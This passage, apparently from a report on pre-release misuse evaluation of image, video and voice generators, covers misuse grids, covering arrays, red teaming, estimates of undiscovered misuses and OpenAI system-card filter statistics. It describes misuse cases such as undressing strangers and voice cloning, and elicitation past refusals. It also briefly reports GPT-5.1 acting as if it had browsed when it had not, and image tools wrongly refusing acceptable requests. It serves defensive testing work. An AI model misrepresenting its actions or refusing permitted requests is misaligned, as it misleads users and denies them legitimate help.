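| Sexual images of adults without consent | 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Sexual images of children | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The obvious harms to consider first are thus impersonation for recordings and sexual images for photos. The low count of falsified-evidence cases involving video is less reliable, because video generators were much worse in early 2024. Marchal and colleagues also relied on media reports, which leave out misuse that nobody noticed or that wasn't newsworthy.

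Hutiri and colleagues, who studied 35 incidents involving synthetic speech, also consider who is affected. People can be harmed as the subject of the generator, by interacting with it, by suffering its effects, or by being excluded from it. In one example, a caller uses a synthetic voice to report a false emergency and send armed police to somebody's home. The people living there may be injured, even though they never used the generator and may not appear in any input. An evaluator who considered only the person whose likeness is used would miss this harm.

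Later taxonomies are broader. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* counted 219 text incidents, 93 image, 76 video and 49 audio, and found that the types of harm depended heavily on the medium. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models that people have adapted for harmful services, built its taxonomy from the usage policies of websites that host models. It makes sense to use both incident reports and policies, but they will miss any harm that journalists haven't yet noticed and companies haven't yet banned.

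### Working through 576 cells

Four input types, eight operations, six subjects and three authorisations give 4 × 8 × 6 × 3 = 576 cells. The input type in each cell is the one that contains the subject, so a photo with a typed instruction counts as a photo. Counting all fifteen combinations of the four input types would give 15 × 8 × 6 × 3 = 2,160 cells. It is easier to keep the smaller grid and note any other required inputs in the entry.

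The evaluator tries to write one sentence in each cell about what somebody would do and who would get hurt. These are some examples:

- **Photo, restore, private adult, no consent.** Someone sharpens a blurred bystander in a news photo, and readers go after whoever resembles the result.
- **Recording, extract, protected work, disputed.** A producer with the singer's permission takes her voice out of a song that a record company owns.
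- **Clip, extend, event, full permission.** A protester continues their own genuine footage with violence that never happened.

The protester owns the footage and could have the consent of everyone in it, but viewers would still be deceived. The evaluator should therefore keep the 192 cells with full permission, even though most will turn out to be harmless. These cells are also useful later for checking whether a safeguard blocks honest users.

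Some cells can be deleted because they make no sense. A sound recording cannot show a passport, so deleting the 24 cells that combine a recording with a document leaves 552. (Someone could read a passport number aloud, but the text cells can cover that.) A cell should be deleted only if the input cannot contain the subject, never because the model seems unable to perform the operation. Before February 2026, for example, many sensible people would have deleted "make a voice from a photo" as impossible.

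### Choosing tests with covering arrays

Listing 552 cells takes little work, but testing them all may take a lot. A standard way for software testers to run fewer tests is to use a *covering array*, a list of tests in which every combination of values for any two factors, or any three, appears at least once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a 2010 guide from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a program that must run on three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. There are 72 possible set-ups, but ten tests are enough to try every pair of components together.

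*ASTRAL* (2025) applies this idea to language models. It crosses safety categories with writing styles and persuasion techniques, and can use pairwise methods to choose which combinations to test.

For the full grid of 576, covering every pair takes at least 48 tests, because there are 8 × 6 = 48 pairs of an operation and a subject and each test contains only one such pair. Likewise, covering every triple takes at least 8 × 6 × 4 = 192 tests. *Mixed Covering Arrays on 3-Uniform Hypergraphs* (Akhtar and Maity, 2015) gives the general rule that covering every triple takes at least as many tests as the product of the sizes of the three largest factors.

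Finding the smallest array is a hard problem in general, but this grid is small enough for a simple recipe that reaches the minimum. Number the options for each factor from zero:

- **Operations:** remove 0, add 1, replace 2, restore 3, extend 4, extract 5, transfer 6, convert 7.
- **Subjects:** private adult 0, public figure 1, child 2, document 3, protected work 4, place or event 5.
- **Inputs:** text 0, photo 1, clip 2, recording 3.
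- **Authorisations:** none 0, disputed 1, full 2.

Each of the 48 tests uses a different pair of an operation and a subject, whose numbers are added together. The remainder after dividing the sum by 4 gives the input, and the remainder after dividing it by 3 gives the authorisation. Every pair of values then appears in at least one test.

The plan misses the misuse that caused the most trouble on Grok. "Replace" is 2 and "private adult" is 0, so the sum is 2, which gives a clip and full permission. The plan therefore tests putting a consenting adult in new clothes on video, but not the same edit to a stranger's photo. A different numbering might include the stranger, but only 16 of the 48 tests can have no consent. The other 32 pairs of an operation and a subject would never be tested without consent.

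The plan for triples is better. It also adds the input's number to the sum, and the remainder after dividing by 3 sets the authorisation. With a photo, the Grok case now adds up to 3, which leaves no remainder and so means no consent. But removing a watermark from a photo adds up to 5, which leaves a remainder of 2 and so means full permission. The 192 tests include unauthorised watermark removal only for a clip.

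NIST warns that testing pairs of values may miss 10% to 40% or more of the bugs in ordinary software. In one NASA application, single values triggered 67% of the failures, pairs brought the total to 93%, and triples to 98%. These figures don't carry over to misuse, because most software bugs involve only one or two factors, while misuse typically depends on three at once: an operation, a subject and a lack of consent.

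The evaluator can avoid much of this difficulty, because a model that can change a volunteer's clothes in a photo can also change a stranger's. One test for each combination of input, operation and subject covers what the model can do at this level of detail, which again means 192 tests, or 184 without recordings of documents. The evaluator then applies each result to all three authorisations. Safeguards still need separate tests, because some products refuse when the user admits that the subject hasn't agreed.

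A company that already has a collection of safety tests doesn't need to start again. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, provides ways to measure how many combinations an existing set covers, whatever its original purpose. According to IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*, tools for generating arrays can leave out impossible combinations.

Even coverage may not be the best approach when only a few tests can be run. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures, combining distorted pictures with misspelt questions in 400 ways. For two of the models, 26% to 29% of the questions that survived each distortion on its own failed under at least one combination. With 25 further tests per question, pairwise arrays found 53% to 57% of these vulnerable questions, while testing combinations in an order learned from other models' failures found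 about 80%. The study looked at mistakes, not misuse, but it suggests starting with whatever worked on earlier models.

### Ranking the cells

The evaluator ranks the cells to decide which to test first. The most important considerations are how severe the harm is, how easy the misuse is, how many people it could affect, and whether the harm can be undone. Hutiri and colleagues report that the OECD's incident database uses similar categories, including severity, scale and reversibility. Ease is worth adding because few of the cases that Marchal and colleagues collected required any skill.

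Here are five cells with invented scores from 1 to 3, where 3 is worst. Ease assumes that the model can perform the operation.

| Candidate use | Severity | Ease | Scale | Hard to undo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo, replace clothes, private adult, no consent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Photo, convert to voice, private adult, no consent | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Recording, transfer voice, private adult, no consent | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
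| Photo, replace details, document, no right to alter it | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Photo, remove watermark, protected work, no licence | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 |

Generating a person's voice from a portrait ranks above ordinary voice cloning because photos are easier to get than recordings. Even a team that thinks the portrait method is unlikely to work has a reason to try it early.

Most of these scores are judgements. Testing can largely settle ease by showing how many attempts a novice needs. Severity is a moral assessment, and victims of a misuse may score it very differently from engineers. Scale is a forecast, and a bad forecast can lead to harm. xAI foresaw sexual deepfakes but not that huge numbers of ordinary users would make them. Adding the scores also assumes that a point of ease is worth as much as a point of severity, and there is no evidence for that.

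At least two people should score each cell separately and record where they disagree, since an average would hide the disagreement. They should also check whether changing the most doubtful score would change the ranking. If xAI's optimism about scale had lowered the first row's scale score from 3 to 1, the row's total would have been 10, still tied for the highest. Sexual images of children should come first whatever their total.

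### Checking the grid against past cases

One way to judge the grid is to see where it would have put the misuses that people found after earlier releases:

| Past case | Cell | Would a team have written it down? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok undressing strangers | Photo, replace, private adult, none | Yes |
| Gemini removing watermarks | Photo, remove, protected work, none | Yes |
| Celebrity voices from ElevenLabs | Recording, transfer, public figure, none | Yes |
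| Grok "unmasking" an immigration agent | Photo, restore, private adult, disputed | Probably |
| False receipts from GPT‑4o | Text, convert, document, none | If they thought of receipts as documents |
| Seedance producing a voice from a portrait | Photo, convert, adult, none | If they went through every output medium |
| o3 finding where a photo was taken | Photo, convert, place, none | Doubtful |
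| GPT‑4o imitating a user's voice unprompted | No cell | No |

The o3 case fits awkwardly. Converting a photo of a place into words also describes writing a caption, and few people would read that cell and think of stalkers. For a chatbot, adding "infer" as a ninth operation would be better, and would bring the grid to 648 cells. The unprompted voice has no cell because the grid lists what users do, and no user asked for that voice. Ordinary HAZOP, which is designed to find malfunctions, would handle it better because "other than" applied to the preset voice describes what went wrong.

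The cases that Marchal and colleagues collected provide a broader check on the grid. Their table links tactics to media 258 times. Of these links, 159 fit the grid at least roughly, including those for impersonation and falsified evidence. The other 99, more than a third, concern invented personas, mass-produced content, or messages tailored to their targets. They have no natural place in the grid because the harm comes from what people do with many outputs, not from the subject of an input.

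This check is biased towards the grid, because whoever draws up the categories already knows which misuses it should find. After the fake receipts of March 2025, it is easy to list "a document that people accept as proof" as a subject. A team working a month earlier might have written "identity document" and missed fake receipts.

To test the grid fairly, the evaluator would write the sentences and the ranking before release and give a dated copy to somebody outside the company. A year later, people who had no part in writing it would collect the misuses reported since release and compare them with that copy. They should count a match only if one of the sentences describes the misuse. Nearly every misuse falls into some cell of the grid, so counting that as a match would put the score close to 100%.

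They can also test the ranking. If it is no better than chance, the top 50 of the 552 cells should contain about 9% of the reported misuses. A tougher test would be to have a second team brainstorm for the same number of hours without a grid. If that team does as well, the grid isn't worth the time.

A working safeguard can make a correct prediction look like a false alarm, because it prevents the predicted misuse. The scorers would need the company's records of blocked requests to tell the difference. Companies may also be reluctant to hand over a list of ways to abuse their product, but they could publish the method and keep the entries private. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which recommends a related technique, asks AI developers to describe their hazard analysis method in their safety frameworks.

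### Too coarse or too large

A sceptic could say that no grid has a useful size. "Photo, replace, private adult, no consent" covers undressing a colleague, putting a rival at a crime scene and giving somebody a silly hat, so a tester would hardly know what to try. Splitting the cells finely enough to separate these would make the list too long to finish. *CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, adapted HAZOP in 2015 to find situations in which software misinterprets images. They report that the analysis took nine experts a year and produced over 900 entries, a delay few companies will accept for a product.

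The objection is right about any grid with uniform detail, but the evaluator can go through the coarse grid quickly and split only the highest-ranked cells. At two minutes each, 552 cells take about 18 hours. Splitting the top 50 by five attributes (face, clothes, voice, words and setting) adds at most 250 entries, many of which will be empty. The whole process takes a small team a few weeks, including arguments about scores.

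Coarse grids can also be informative. Yang and colleagues used only 66 cells, crossing eleven categories of risk with safe and unsafe pictures and three kinds of instruction. An image editor from Google refused 87.1% of requests with a harmful instruction, and one from OpenAI refused 81.6%. When the picture was unsafe but the instruction was neutral, such as a request to improve the quality, the rates fell to 24.2% and 22.4%. They acknowledge that it is debatable whether an editor should refuse to brighten a violent picture, since it might be a news photo. But the gap suggests that refusals depended mainly on the words, which a test of instructions alone would not have revealed.

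The remaining weakness is that a serious misuse can stay hidden in a cell that nobody splits because it looked harmless at a two-minute glance and got a low score. People who explore the product without a grid are the most likely to find such a misuse.

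## Searching beyond the list and estimating what is missing

A finished grid holds the misuses that one team could imagine in a few weeks. To find others, an evaluator needs people with different experience, records of what users have tried before, or a model that proposes its own tests. New misuses turn up more and more slowly, and the evaluator eventually has to stop looking. The evaluator can roughly estimate how many misuses were missed from how often the searchers found the same one twice.

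### Outside testers and people at risk

*Red teaming* means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find out what harm it can do. OpenAI has brought in outsiders for this since DALL·E 2 in 2022, and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes some of the results. During red teaming, GPT‑4o answered in its user's voice, the case that has no cell in the grid. Red teamers also found that GPT‑4 could encrypt and decrypt text, so OpenAI built further tests of that ability.

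What testers find depends on their instructions. When OpenAI wants to learn about new risks, it often lets red teamers explore as they like. For known risks, it may specify what to test and how to report it. An evaluator who wants to find misuses outside a grid should leave the instructions open. The evaluator should probably also keep the grid from the testers until they have finished, or they will spend their time filling in its cells.

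Testers' findings also depend on which version they can access. An early version without safeguards can show the model's unrestrained behavior, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that such versions are harder to use and may not show everything the model can do. Testers with the finished product see what the public will see, including buttons like the one Grok put on other people's photos.

The choice of people also affects which misuses are found. For GPT‑4, OpenAI gave priority to fields such as natural science and cybersecurity, and for DALL·E 3 to misinformation and bias. Experts in those fields will mostly find misuses in those fields. People whom a misuse would hurt may think of others. For example, someone who has left a violent partner may ask whether the view from a window reveals their location, which few chemists would think to test. Pan Tianhong and the artists who objected to Grok's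 button each spotted the misuse that affected them, which suggests that including such people helps.

Red teaming can harm testers, who have to think like abusers and look at what the model produces. Ahmad and colleagues are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups, and recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support. Red teaming is also expensive, so teams tend to be small and have little time. They are therefore likely to miss misuses that are found only when thousands of people experiment with a model.

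### Early-access trials

A company can recruit some of those bored people by giving a few hundred ordinary users early access to the product. Pan's discovery came during such a test, early enough for ByteDance to act on it. ElevenLabs opened its test to everyone, and the misuse it revealed harmed the celebrities whose voices 4chan users cloned.

A small, invitation-only trial avoids most of that harm but loses some of the information, because participants know that the company has their names and can read their requests. They will find accidents, jokes and odd combinations of features, but a blackmailer is unlikely to volunteer, or to misbehave if he does. Trusted business partners, like those OpenAI chose for Voice Engine, are even less likely to try anything shameful.

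### What earlier users did

Companies that already have a product can study what people asked of it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT‑5 series. They cut off old conversations after a user's message, had a newer model write the next reply, and searched the replies automatically for new kinds of bad behaviour. In a retrospective test, the search found the one significant new kind they knew of, in which GPT‑5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had looked something up.

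Williams and colleagues were looking for misbehaviour by the model, but an evaluator could search the same conversations for misuse by people. Real requests include things that nobody at the company would have invented. OpenAI's processing system could not handle file attachments, so the researchers left out every conversation that had one. Those conversations matter most for listing what people do with uploaded photos and recordings.

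Old conversations also reflect the old product, so they won't include requests to change the clothes in a photo if users couldn't upload one. The researchers warn against relying on their results after a step change in what a model can do. Rare failures are also easy to miss, since even a sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million.

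A company can learn how people misuse rival models from the news and from forums where users swap techniques, even though it can't read its rivals' logs. By May 2025, anyone building an image editor could have learned from press reports how people were misusing Grok. Fraud and blackmail are harder to learn about this way, because people who profit from a technique have little reason to post it.

### Models that propose and test tasks

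*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses one language model, the "scientist", to invent tasks for another, the "subject", which can be a second copy of the same model. The scientist looks at a random selection of earlier tasks and writes a new one as a short program, with instructions and a way to score the answer. It then compares the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it is too similar. The subject attempts each remaining task several times, and the system records what it consistently can and cannot do.

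With GPT‑4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that passed the novelty filter, at roughly ten cents each. The tasks fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. GPT‑4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed at three consecutive steps of arithmetic. Human judges considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and largely agreed with the automatic scores (F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 out of a maximum of 1). The automatic scores were slightly too high, and agreement was lower on tasks that people rated very difficult.

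The choice of scientist made a big difference. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 invented the tasks for GPT‑4o, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 new ones in 46 groups, many of them stranger. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists. These models are now old, and current ones would probably explore better.

The experiments covered single exchanges in text, and the scientist was looking for interesting abilities rather than ways to hurt people. To use the method on the hypothetical video generator, an evaluator would have to ask for tasks in which somebody gets hurt, and a model trained to avoid harm might refuse to suggest them. Automatic scoring would also be harder than checking a sum, because whether a video would humiliate a particular woman depends on her and on who sees it. The OpenAI team's newer method doesn't require inventing requests, but it can only find what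 people have already asked for.

After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new, so it had not run out of new ones. The share of proposals that are still new is a useful measure for any search, including one by people.

### Estimating the next discovery

Suppose that red teamers and trial users of the video generator report 60 findings. Each report of a misuse counts as one finding, so ten people who report the same misuse make ten findings. The evaluator sorts the 60 findings into 25 distinct misuses. Nine came up once, six twice, and the other ten account for the remaining 39 findings.

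Take any of the 60 findings and imagine that it arrived last. It would have been a new discovery only if nobody else had reported that use, which is true of nine findings. The chance that the next finding is new is therefore about

9 / 60 = 15%

This is the *Good–Turing estimate*, the number of uses seen once divided by the number of findings. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited Alan Turing, who had developed it while breaking Enigma codes.

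The *Chao1 estimate*, which ecologists use for counting species, gives a minimum for the number of uses nobody has found. If many uses came up once and few came up twice, there are probably many more that came up zero times. With n findings, f₁ uses seen once and f₂ seen twice, the minimum is

(n − 1)/n × f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 59/60 × 81/12 ≈ 6.6

So at least about 7 uses remain unseen, and the total is at least about 32.

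*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these estimates into software testing. Programmers often test software with a *fuzzer*, a tool that feeds it huge numbers of random inputs. Böhme treated each input as an animal caught in a forest and each behaviour of the program as a species. He ran a fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as testing went on. On one program, he predicted how much of the code the fuzzer would reach later. Eight of eleven predictions were within one percentage point, but he missed a sudden jump of about 12 points that happened because the fuzzer adapted its search to what it had found, as human testers do all the time.

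The evaluator has to keep duplicate reports for these estimates to work. Teams usually delete them to tidy the list, but then every use appears once and the Good–Turing estimate is 100%.

### A cross-check with two teams

Suppose the findings came from two teams working separately. Team A found 18 of the uses and team B found 15, with 8 in common, which again makes 25. Team B found 8 of team A's 18, or 44%. If team B also found 44% of all the uses that exist, the total is about 34, because 15 is 44% of 34.

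Ecologists call this *capture–recapture*, because they use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The Chapman version corrects a bias in small samples:

(18 + 1) × (15 + 1) / (8 + 1) − 1 ≈ 32.8

That gives about 33 uses in total, of which 8 are unseen. This is close to the Chao1 figure of 32, but the agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because both calculations use the same findings and both come out too low if everybody thinks of the same things.

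### How wrong the estimates can be

Suppose there are 50 misuses, 20 obvious and 30 obscure, and each of two teams finds 14 of the obvious ones and 3 of the obscure ones. Even if the teams never speak to each other, they should have about 10 of the obvious misuses in common and probably none of the obscure ones, which gives them 24 together. The Chapman estimate of the total is about 28, so the evaluator would expect four or five more misuses when 26 remain. Teams from the same company who have read the same news are likely to overlap even more.

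Sorting the findings is just as delicate. It is a matter of judgement whether putting a colleague in a swimsuit and putting her in underwear are one use or two. Changing a single decision in the example has these effects:

| Change | Uses found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance the next is new | Unseen, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 9 | 6 | 15% | 7 |
| Merge two uses seen once | 24 | 7 | 7 | 12% | 3 |
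| Split a use seen twice | 26 | 11 | 5 | 18% | 12 |

The minimum number of unseen uses ranges from 3 to 12, depending on one entry. The evaluator should therefore write the rules for merging before counting, have two people sort the findings independently, and publish both results.

Findings also come in clusters, because a tester who discovers one trick will try variations of it the same day. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies both estimates to language-model output, handles grouped data by averaging over 150 random orders, but acknowledges that shuffling does not make the data independent. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose checking an estimate by grouping the same data into larger or smaller units and seeing whether the estimate changes. They planned to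 try this on 32 real programs because the reliability of such estimates in software testing was still unsettled. An evaluator could count each use once per tester, then once per tester per day, and distrust the estimate if the two results differ a lot.

Sixty findings are also too few for a precise estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a bound on the error of the Good–Turing estimate that holds however common or rare the different uses are. For 60 findings and 95% confidence, the bound is 67 percentage points either way, which is too wide to be useful. Narrowing it to 5 points would take more than 10,000 findings. The typical error is much smaller than this worst case, but with an estimate of 15%, the true figure could easily be 5% or 25%.

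Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) are more optimistic. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, they argue that the Good–Turing estimate tends to be too high, because some uses seen once are fairly common and came up only once by chance. That is true on average, but in their simulation of 20 equally common bugs, with 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true value only 53% of the time. A company gets only one trial, so it shouldn't treat the estimate as an upper bound.

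### Why the public will find more

The most serious problem is that the 15% applies only to the next finding by the same sort of tester. Böhme compares this to fishing, where you can't learn about fish smaller than the net's mesh from what you catch. Testing with polite volunteers has the same limit. The public includes people who want money, revenge or attention, and they will try things that no volunteer did.

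The public also runs far more sessions than a trial does. A misuse that comes up in one session in 100,000 will almost certainly not appear in a trial of 500. With a million sessions a day, about ten people a day will find it, and one of them may post it. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) describes a similar pattern in software, where the rate at which people discover security holes falls over time but has a long tail, so some surface only after many years.

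Testers also have to recognise a misuse when they see one. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) notes that statistical guarantees cover only the kinds of failure that the testing method can detect. If nobody on the team thinks of a street name as dangerous, a model could reveal somebody's address in every session without the team recording it as a misuse.

Rare misuses may be the worst ones, and neither estimate measures severity. An evaluator could accept missing seven ways to add a silly hat to a picture of a politician, but not one way to make sexual images of children. The evaluator can at least check how severe the uses that came up only once are, since those are the best clue to the ones still unseen. If four of the nine are severe, the search should continue whatever the total is.

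### When to stop

The estimate goes up and down by chance, so a team that recalculates it after every session and stops once it drops below, say, 10% will tend to stop when it happens to be too low.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this with an imaginary gambler, who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session is below 10%. In a simplified version, the gambler starts with £1. Each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.05, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.55. If the chance is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

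0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1

which makes the game fair. If the chance is higher, the gambler loses on average. Someone who starts a fair game with £1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. So the team can check after every session and stop when the gambler reaches £20, with 95% confidence that the chance has fallen below 10%. This takes 62 sessions if nothing new ever turns up, and longer if something does.

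The full method combines many bet sizes and starting points. Li and colleagues tried it on records of about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure. The method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. When a language model labeled most of the failures, a more reliable judge had to check only about 900 sessions, but the total rose to almost 9,000. A 10% threshold is also very lax for a product with millions of users.

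A team with a smaller budget can estimate what more searching would find. A formula that Böhme took from ecology predicts that another 60 findings in the video example would reveal about 5 new uses and lower the chance of further discoveries from 15% to about 4%. The usual advice is not to predict beyond a doubling of the effort. Finding five more misuses seems well worth another few weeks of testing, especially since the formula relies on the Chao1 minimum and so probably predicts too few.

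### What to put in a release report

No published release report appears to have used Good–Turing, Chao1 or capture–recapture to estimate how many misuses are missing from its list. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) instead uses related methods to estimate how well a machine-learning system's data cover the situations it will meet in use.

Williams and colleagues give the closest figure tied to a release. For GPT‑5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about one in 35,000 ChatGPT replies. They checked about 700,000 replies after the release and found none. The result assumes that their search would detect anything that appeared at least ten times and that there were no more than ten new kinds to find. It also concerns the model's own misbehaviour rather than people's misuse of it.

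A company could still report these estimates for misuse if it also says who searched, for how long, with what access, and how it merged the findings. For the video generator, it could report that two teams found 25 misuses, that about one in seven further findings by similar testers would probably be new, and that at least 3 to 12 misuses remain unfound, depending on how they are counted. The company should not convert this into a percentage of all misuses found, because the estimated total is only a minimum.

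A high estimate is a good reason to keep searching, since most of the likely errors make the estimate too low. A low estimate is a much weaker reason to release the model, because the testers may have found nearly everything or may all have looked in the same places.

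## Testing which candidate uses work

The grid and the search give the evaluator of the video generator a few hundred candidate uses. The model cannot perform some of them, so the evaluator runs probes to find out which. A tester may wrongly count a smeared, unrecognisable face as a success. A tester may also mark a use as "fails" when the model could do it well with a better prompt. This second error is worse, because nobody is likely to look at that entry again.

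### Designing a probe

Of the five scored examples, replacing the clothes of a private adult who has not agreed to it had the highest total. A tester can't use a photo of such a person, because that would do to her what the test aims to prevent. A consenting volunteer can stand in, because the model receives the same kind of file either way. Volunteers should know which edits the tester will make and who will see them, and should be free to withdraw. For the more degrading edits, it is kinder to use a synthetic face that belongs to nobody. But the model being tested may reproduce generated faces unusually well, so the tester still needs a few volunteers for comparison.

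Each probe has an allowed and a disallowed version that differ as little as possible. Using one photo of a volunteer who has agreed to both, the tester might ask for a winter coat and then for lingerie. The two results together are more informative than either alone:

| Winter coat | Lingerie | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | A confirmed use with no working safeguard |
| Works | Refused | The model can probably do it, and a safeguard stops it |
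| Works | Comes out badly | The model is worse at this kind of clothing |
| Comes out badly | Comes out badly | The model can't change clothes, or the tester asked badly |
| Refused | Refused | A safeguard also blocks honest users |

The winter coat is a positive control, a test that should succeed if the equipment is working. Without it, a tester who gets five poor lingerie pictures can't tell whether the model is unable to make convincing ones or the photo was unsuitable.

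Probes should include both famous and unknown people. A model may preserve a film star's face through an edit because its training data held thousands of photos of her, but fail to preserve an ordinary person's. Safeguards may differ too, since a filter that recognises politicians won't protect a schoolteacher. Testing whether a model can generate a person's voice from a portrait also requires comparing famous and unknown people.

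One attempt is not enough to test a use, because the same request gives a different result each time. If a use works one time in ten, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), but somebody who makes thirty attempts has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. The tester should record the share of attempts that worked, and try the top-ranked uses far more than ten times.

A pass or fail result also discards useful information. A scale might give 0 if nothing relevant changed, 1 if the change is visible but would fool nobody, 2 if it would pass on a phone screen, and 3 if it survives a close look. A use that scores 1 is worth testing again at the next update. Likeness needs a separate score from people who know the volunteer. When the operation is unmasking, a convincing picture of the wrong person should score high for harm and zero for accuracy.

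People can't grade thousands of pictures quickly, so companies use models. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, its April 2026 image generator, an automated grader judged each test picture ten times and OpenAI took the consensus. This reduces random errors, but a grader that doesn't recognise a forged prescription will probably miss it all ten times, so a person still has to check a sample.

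### The model first, then the product

A company should test the model with its safeguards switched off before it tests the product. OpenAI roughly followed this order in March 2025, when its staff tested the raw capabilities of GPT‑4o's image generator and used the results to decide what outside red teamers should focus on.

Testing the model without its safeguards shows what misuses would become possible if those safeguards were weakened or removed. A team may later loosen a filter that annoys customers, sell access through a developer interface or release the weights. Testing only the finished product is cheaper and covers what users will have, but it misses any ability hidden by a refusal.

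The product test has to cover each way of reaching the model, because a filter in the app may be missing from the developer interface. Comparing the two rounds shows how much the safeguards achieve. Outside evaluators often have access only to the product. When it refuses, they should record "refused, ability unknown" rather than "fails".

Safeguards are harder to switch off when the developer has trained the model itself to refuse. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that reasons and uses tools such as web search before drawing. In tests with requests for forbidden pictures, 22.0% of the images from the ordinary mode broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 6.7% of those from thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the drop to training that teaches the thinking model to turn such requests into safe ones, so the lower rate doesn't show that thinking mode is worse at drawing the forbidden pictures.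 OpenAI would need a version without the training to measure that.

### How a working use can look absent

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, and weak elicitation is probably the most common reason testers wrongly mark a use as "fails". Veo 3's success at mirroring a pattern depended so heavily on the prompt's wording that a tester who used the worst prompt would have removed the operation from the list.

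A model that nearly always refuses may still be unsafe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) sent language models the same requests for dangerous information many times. Many requests had a small chance of producing the information, often below 1%, so a tester who sent each request once would almost never see it.

If an attempt fails, the tester can reword the request, use a sharper photo, supply an example of the result, or give the task to someone who uses such tools professionally. If users will be able to fine-tune the model, the tester should fine-tune it too. How long to persist depends on who might want the result. Half an hour of attempts by a novice is a fair test for a prank, but testing for blackmail should take longer, because a blackmailer with a financial motive will spend days on it.

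No tester can try everything, so the entry should state the effort as well as the result, for example "Failed in 40 attempts, two testers, one afternoon." The next team can then judge how much weight to give the result, and a manager is less likely to mistake a hurried afternoon of testing for proof that the model is incapable.

### Three system cards from OpenAI

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's risks and tests. OpenAI's cards for three generations of image generator, from March 2025 to September 2026, contain some of the most detailed public results of this kind, and they show how hard such results are to compare.

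In March 2025, OpenAI named three abilities of GPT‑4o's image generator that posed new risks: transforming images that users supply, producing realistic photographs, and following detailed instructions. OpenAI turned thousands of conversations from outside red teamers into an automated test with two scores. One measured how often the product avoided unsafe output, and the other measured how often it avoided refusing an acceptable request.

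Letting the chat model refuse requests, in addition to filtering prompts and outputs, cut the product's unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. On the red teamers' examples of violent, abusive or hateful pictures, wrongful refusals rose more, from 8.3% to 20.5%. Whether the added refusals are worthwhile depends on how bad the extra blocked pictures were, which these rates don't measure.

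The published scores also don't show how well the product handled the new risk, uploaded photos of strangers. OpenAI generated some test conversations with uploaded images and some without, but didn't publish separate scores for the two groups. A further test, based on real-world scenarios, used only text prompts.

The April 2026 test of Images 2.0 used prompts that OpenAI had written to produce forbidden images. In the ordinary mode, the model generated 3,112 images, and the grader judged that 685 of them broke the rules. An image filter caught 598 of the 685. A prompt filter caught 529, including 60 that the image filter missed. Together they caught 658 and missed 27, which is 3.9% of the forbidden images and 0.87% of all 3,112 images.

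The image filter missed 12.7% of the forbidden pictures and the prompt filter missed 22.8%. Using both was clearly better than using one, but if their mistakes were unrelated, both would have missed only about 20 pictures. They missed more than that because each filter was somewhat more likely to miss a picture that the other had missed.

In thinking mode, the filters missed 58 of 464 forbidden pictures, or 12.5%, a much larger share than in the ordinary mode, probably because the model had already refused the blatant requests and left the filters with the subtle ones. The misses made up 0.84% of all 6,944 images, almost the same rate as in the ordinary mode. OpenAI had to run the same prompts more than once to collect enough forbidden pictures, so there were far fewer different prompts than images.

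For September's test, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) gives an unsafe rate of 1.09% for Sunburst, one of the two models in the release, and 1.41% for the other, Flare. These are the three headline results:

| | March 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | GPT‑4o image generation | Images 2.0, ordinary mode | Images 2.5, Sunburst |
| Test material | Outside red teamers' conversations | Prompts written to produce forbidden pictures | A fixed set of such prompts |
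| Unsafe result | Output that breaks policy, with all safeguards on | Forbidden picture that both filters missed | Forbidden picture that the safeguards would have shown |
| Rate | 2.9% | 0.87% | 1.09% |
| Wrongful refusals reported | Yes | No | No |

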